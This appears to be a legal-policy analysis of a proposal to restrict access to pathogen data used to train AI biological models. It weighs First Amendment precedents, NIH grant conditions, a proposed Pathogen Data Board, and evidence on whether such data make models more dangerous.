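Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by the University of Virginia academic who wrote about tiered access, applies this exception to the events of early 2020. Researchers openly shared the first genome sequence of the new coronavirus on January 10. Vaccine developers chose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to decide whether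 to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

The proposal could also restrict data on viruses related to the one causing an outbreak. Pannu said in the podcast that designers worked so fast in 2020 partly because earlier research on the first SARS virus had shown them which protein mattered. Under the proposal, much of that research might have been at BDL-3, and the first SARS virus was not the one causing the outbreak. Approved scientists could still have used the research, but everyone else would have had to apply for access during the emergency.

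Congress could extend the exception to related viruses and have it take effect automatically when officials declare a health emergency. But data that become public during an outbreak stay public, so a broad exception would gradually expose much of the data the law was meant to protect.

### The Pathogen Data Board

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would specify which virus families, measured properties and amounts of data put a project at each level, and would revise these rules regularly.

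A scientist would classify her own project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the board. A committee at her institution or in her region would then review her decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the more worrying kinds of experiment itself. If she disagreed, she could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues point to existing appeal tribunals at the Environmental Protection Agency and the health department.

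The proposal calls for a new board because NIH funds so much of the research that it would otherwise have to judge. The rules would cover every scientist, whoever funds the work.

Universities or other institutions would run the secure systems to government standards. Pannu said researchers had often been unhappy with government-run systems. Because the systems need enough computing power to train AI models, Congress would pay to build a shared platform, and user fees would cover its upkeep.

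If Congress is slow to act, NIH could write the first version of the rules for its own grantees. It did something similar with early rules on human experiments and genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues call rules from NIH alone undesirable but better than waiting for Congress.

The draft relies on a standard that it criticizes as vague. It faults older federal policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet it defines each restricted level as data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn something. The authors expect the board to replace this wording with objective rules, and a court would probably require them.

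### The virus table under an NIH grant

If the virus in the invented table belongs to a family that infects people, the table will be at least BDL-3, because the laboratory plans to measure how well several hundred variants spread. It might belong at BDL-4 if some variants spread better than the natural virus, but the laboratory cannot know that before the experiment. If the committee settles on BDL-3, the laboratory must put the table in a secure system and may not post it.

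If NIH paid for the work, this duty would be a grant term. It would cover only measurements made with grant money, so it seems to satisfy the Supreme Court's 2013 decision on the anti-prostitution pledge.

The laboratory would cite *Stanford v. Sullivan*, in which Judge Greene rejected a clause that could delay preliminary findings on an artificial heart by a few months, whereas a BDL-3 restriction has no end date. The restriction could also affect scientists who use the table later, since the host checks their results before releasing them. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* identifies properly classified research as the clearest case for restricting publication, and this table would be unclassified.

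The government could cite *Snepp v. United States* (1980) in response. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writings for review and then published a book without doing so. The Supreme Court enforced the promise and let the government take his profits. But Snepp had worked with the agency's secrets, whereas NIH would have given the laboratory money but no confidential information.

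I think the grant term would probably survive if NIH let the laboratory publish its methods, conclusions and summary figures and restricted only the full table. The scientists could then take part in public debate about their work, and the term would look like a rule on storing a federally funded product. If NIH also reviewed the article, the case would be much closer to Stanford's.

### Are the measurements speech?

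Suppose a private laboratory makes the same table with its own money and wants to post it, but Congress has passed a law that puts the table at BDL-3.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* is its best precedent. Vermont pharmacies sold records of doctors' prescriptions to data companies, which analyzed them for drug makers. The drug makers' sales staff used the reports to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them. Vermont barred the sale or use of the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but let researchers and others obtain them. The state argued that it was regulating a commodity. An appeals court had compared such records to beef jerky when it took the same view of a similar New Hampshire law.

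The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Vermont. Justice Kennedy wrote that facts are the starting point for much of the speech that advances human knowledge, and he found a "strong argument" that the records themselves were speech. He said the Court did not have to decide whether data deserve an exception, because Vermont had singled out particular speakers and messages. Justice Breyer dissented, viewing the law as ordinary regulation of commerce.

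*Sorrell* is therefore a little less conclusive on data than lawyers often suggest, and in 2026 the Third Circuit declined to treat *Sorrell*'s statement about information as binding. The First Amendment argument for protecting the virus table is still stronger than it was for the pharmacy records, because scientists would read the table and argue about it.

BDL-3 also resembles Vermont's law in a way that would trouble a judge, because access depends on the applicant's purpose. A host might approve a vaccine project and refuse a different one, and Vermont's mistake was to allow some uses of the same facts and forbid others. The government would say that Vermont disliked salesmen's persuasion, while the data rule is meant to prevent weapons. That is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it does more to justify the restriction than to show that the table is not speech.

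### Which test would apply

The restricted levels look content-based because they are defined by subject. A table on how well a human virus spreads is at BDL-3, while an equally large table on how well wheat grows is at BDL-0.

One of the government's replies is based on *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule is not content-based merely because an official must read a sign to apply it. But Austin's rule depended on whether a sign advertised something at the same location, whatever the product was, while the proposal assigns levels by the data's topic.

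The government would rely more heavily on *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court treated concern about China's data collection as a content-neutral reason for the law. The board could likewise say that it is concerned about data collection by people training AI models, not about what virologists tell one another. The Court also deferred to the government's predictions about what China might do.

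That argument would be more convincing if the board regulated by quantity, as the proposal allows. Its rule might leave a scientist free to print a few dozen measurements in an article and restrict only machine-readable tables large enough to train a model. The rule would then resemble the copyright law in *Corley*, which the Second Circuit upheld because it targeted what a program did. The laboratory would reply that other scientists need the full table to check its work, and that a model can learn about the virus from a large table only because of the facts in it. I find that reply stronger. The justices also assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law, and warned that their ruling was narrow.

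*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) may be more useful to the government. Texas required pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults. The law singled out sexual material, but the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. The Court reasoned that children have no right to see such material and that the law burdened adults only incidentally. The government could argue that BDL-2's identity check likewise leaves the data available to everyone entitled to them.

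BDL-3 requires much more than a birth date. A virologist must get approval for her project, whereas an adult in Texas did not have to explain why she wanted to watch a film. No court has held that some adults lack a right to read scientific measurements. Courts may therefore apply a more lenient test to the lower levels than to BDL-3, even though the lower levels cover far more data that pose little risk.

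### Classification in advance

If the laboratory must submit its plans to a committee and may post the table only if the committee classifies it as BDL-0, the law is a licensing scheme for publication. The committee would decide only what the scientist may do with her results, not whether she may do the experiment. The government might still call the scheme a permit for an experiment, since she applies before she has any data.

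The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a theatre in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The state conceded that the film would have passed. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure was defective, and it set out three requirements:

- The censor must prove that the speech is unprotected.
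- Any restraint before a court rules must be brief and last for a fixed time.
- The censor must promptly approve the film or go to court, and the court must decide quickly.

The proposal partly meets the second requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a guaranteed timeline but don't give a number of days or say what happens if the committee misses the deadline. The appeal is also inadequate, because the scientist has to start it and it goes to an administrative tribunal, whereas a judge would want the government to go to court.

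The government might cite *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), in which some of the justices excused a city from going to court when it refused licences to sexually oriented businesses, partly because the city was not judging the content of any particular film or book. That reason would not apply to a BDL committee, which would judge a particular dataset.

Congress could fix most of this. It could let the laboratory publish if the committee missed its deadline, and require the board to sue within a set time to stop publication. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading it to give officials 14 days to go to court and the judge another 60 to decide. A court could examine the virus table in private on a similar schedule. Starting the review early also helps, since a committee that finishes while the experiment is still running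 does not delay publication.

Even with these safeguards, the government would have to justify keeping the virus table from the public indefinitely. The Court developed the safeguards mainly for censors looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. A film board that followed them could permanently suppress only speech that a judge had found unprotected, and the virus table fits none of the recognized categories of unprotected speech. The rule would almost certainly fail Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. The government's realistic hope is that a court treats the rule as a limit on access, not a complete ban on publication, and applies strict scrutiny instead.

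### Strict scrutiny and the evidence

The government's best precedent for surviving strict scrutiny is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Several American groups wanted to teach two foreign organizations on the government's terrorist list, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The ban on helping them depended on content because it covered training that conveyed a specific skill or specialized knowledge but allowed speech that conveyed neither. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three under a demanding test that it has since described as strict scrutiny. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that when the government is trying to prevent harm in national security and foreign affairs, it need not prove every step leading to that harm.

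A table of virus measurements is specialized knowledge, and judging its harm also requires prediction. But the private laboratory wants to publish independently and domestically. The ban did not cover independent publication, and the Court declined to assume that Congress could ban similar help to domestic organizations.

The laboratory's lawyers would prefer to rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to children and offered psychological studies to show that the games made them aggressive. The Supreme Court found that the studies showed only a correlation, and held that the state had to bear the risk of uncertainty. Pannu argued to Axios that people have often failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth guarding against the worst case without knowing when it might happen. That is a sensible reason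 for a legislature to act, but it would not be enough under *Brown*. A court might give it some weight under *Humanitarian Law Project*.

A judge would then want to know whether the restricted data make models more dangerous. Developers who left virus data out of ESM3 and Evo 2 found that the models did worse on viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some of them trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus could escape immunity. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a 2025 paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and others, had identified a lack of functional data as one of the limits on models.

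The laboratory could cite the Evo 2 experiment in its own favor, because the researchers improved the model with plain sequences, without adding any measurements of what the viruses do. The framework would place new sequences of that kind at BDL-1 and would not restrict existing ones. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and that the framework would need revision if models can generalize that well. They cite the Stanford project that designed viruses to kill bacteria. Bloomfield used the same project in his Fordham Now interview as an example of why the risk is serious. The project shows that AI can help design a virus, but it weakens the case for controlling that risk by restricting functional data.

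*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts also question whether leaving out pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous abilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. It cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) raised a related difficulty. Limiting a model through its data mainly means excluding large amounts of data from training, but the most competitive AI systems learn from enormous general collections and are specialized afterwards. This is a serious objection to BDL-1, which would put whole classes of virus sequences behind a login. It applies less to BDL-3, which covers narrower data and lets approved scientists train models on them. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological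 Models* (2026), which summarizes the same report's chapter on data, says that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structure. The government could cite this scarcity to support restrictions, since a large new dataset matters more when few others exist.

Even a very capable model produces only a design, and someone still has to make the virus. To test whether AI helps with laboratory work, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in the summer of 2025 to use the internet with or without AI chatbots while attempting tasks that resemble steps in virus research. About 5% of the chatbot group and 7% of the other group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot users did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be chance.

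The laboratory would cite this trial to show that harm is remote. The trial is fair evidence that novices found the work hard in 2025, even with help. But it tested chatbots, which have since improved, and not biological models. It also provides no evidence about trained virologists, who already have the laboratory skills and might gain most from a better design. I expect a judge would give it some weight on how soon harm could follow and almost none on whether functional data make a biological model dangerous.

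The rule must also be the least restrictive one that works. The laboratory would offer DNA screening as an alternative that hardly affects speech, and Pannu supports making screening mandatory. The government would answer that no safeguard is reliable by itself, which is why Pannu recommends several layers. It would still have to show what restricting data adds to the other layers, which is harder because the law does not restrict open files. Congress may address one part of a problem first, but doing so has to make a difference.

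The proposal's uncertain scope is another weakness. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, calls it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover other biological data too. If experts don't know how broad the rule must be, the government will struggle to prove that it has chosen the narrowest rule that works.

In their Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed the proposal on the premise that American laboratories generate most of the data at the higher levels. An American rule could therefore have a real effect for a while, even without covering foreign data. But the proposal's authors accept that it will work in the long run only if other countries with major laboratories adopt similar rules.

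On the present evidence, I think the private laboratory would probably win against BDL-3. The government's chances would improve considerably if researchers trained the same model with and without functional data and found a large difference in dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues call for this kind of test. Researchers could run it inside a trusted research environment so that the dangerous version of the model never left. Congress could then limit the law to the few kinds of data responsible for the difference and record the results as legislative findings.

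### What NIH could do without Congress

NIH could begin with new grants. The federal research policy of 2026 already requires agencies to review the riskiest experiments before they award money, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, so NIH could ask about data at the same time. The two approaches are not fully compatible, because the new policy judges research by its possible consequences rather than by a limited list of pathogens, while the Pathogen Data Board is supposed to give scientists objective rules that leave little to judgment.

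Reagan's directive NSDD-189 is a bigger obstacle, because it bars restrictions on unclassified, federally funded fundamental research unless a statute provides for them, and no statute provides for these. Until the President amends the directive, a grantee could fairly complain that NIH was ignoring government policy, though such a directive does not usually give anyone a right to sue.

| Part of the proposal | What NIH could do now | What would need Congress |
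|---|---|---|
| Data levels | Put them in new grants, once the President has amended NSDD-189 | Apply them to laboratories without federal money |
| Virus data in NIH's own databases | Move new high-risk entries into controlled access | Exempt them clearly from public-records requests |
| Deadlines and appeals | Promise quick decisions and set up an internal appeal | Create an independent tribunal and make the government go to court |
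| Trusted research environments | Support a few through grants | Pay for a national platform with enough computing power |
| Pathogen Data Board | Convene an advisory panel | Give an independent board power to make binding rules |

If NIH held the only copy of the table, officials would need an exemption to refuse a journalist's public-records request for it. The 2016 exemption for data that could identify a research participant would not apply, because virus measurements don't identify anyone. Such requests would be less likely to succeed if the data stayed with universities, as Pannu prefers for other reasons.

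Congress would also have to decide how independent the board should be. Bloomfield and colleagues mainly want it to be independent of NIH and of the scientists it oversees. A laboratory might worry more about a President who used the levels to suppress research he disliked. Since *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect agency leaders from dismissal, so the statute should not depend on that protection alone. Firm definitions and quick access to a judge would protect the laboratory better.
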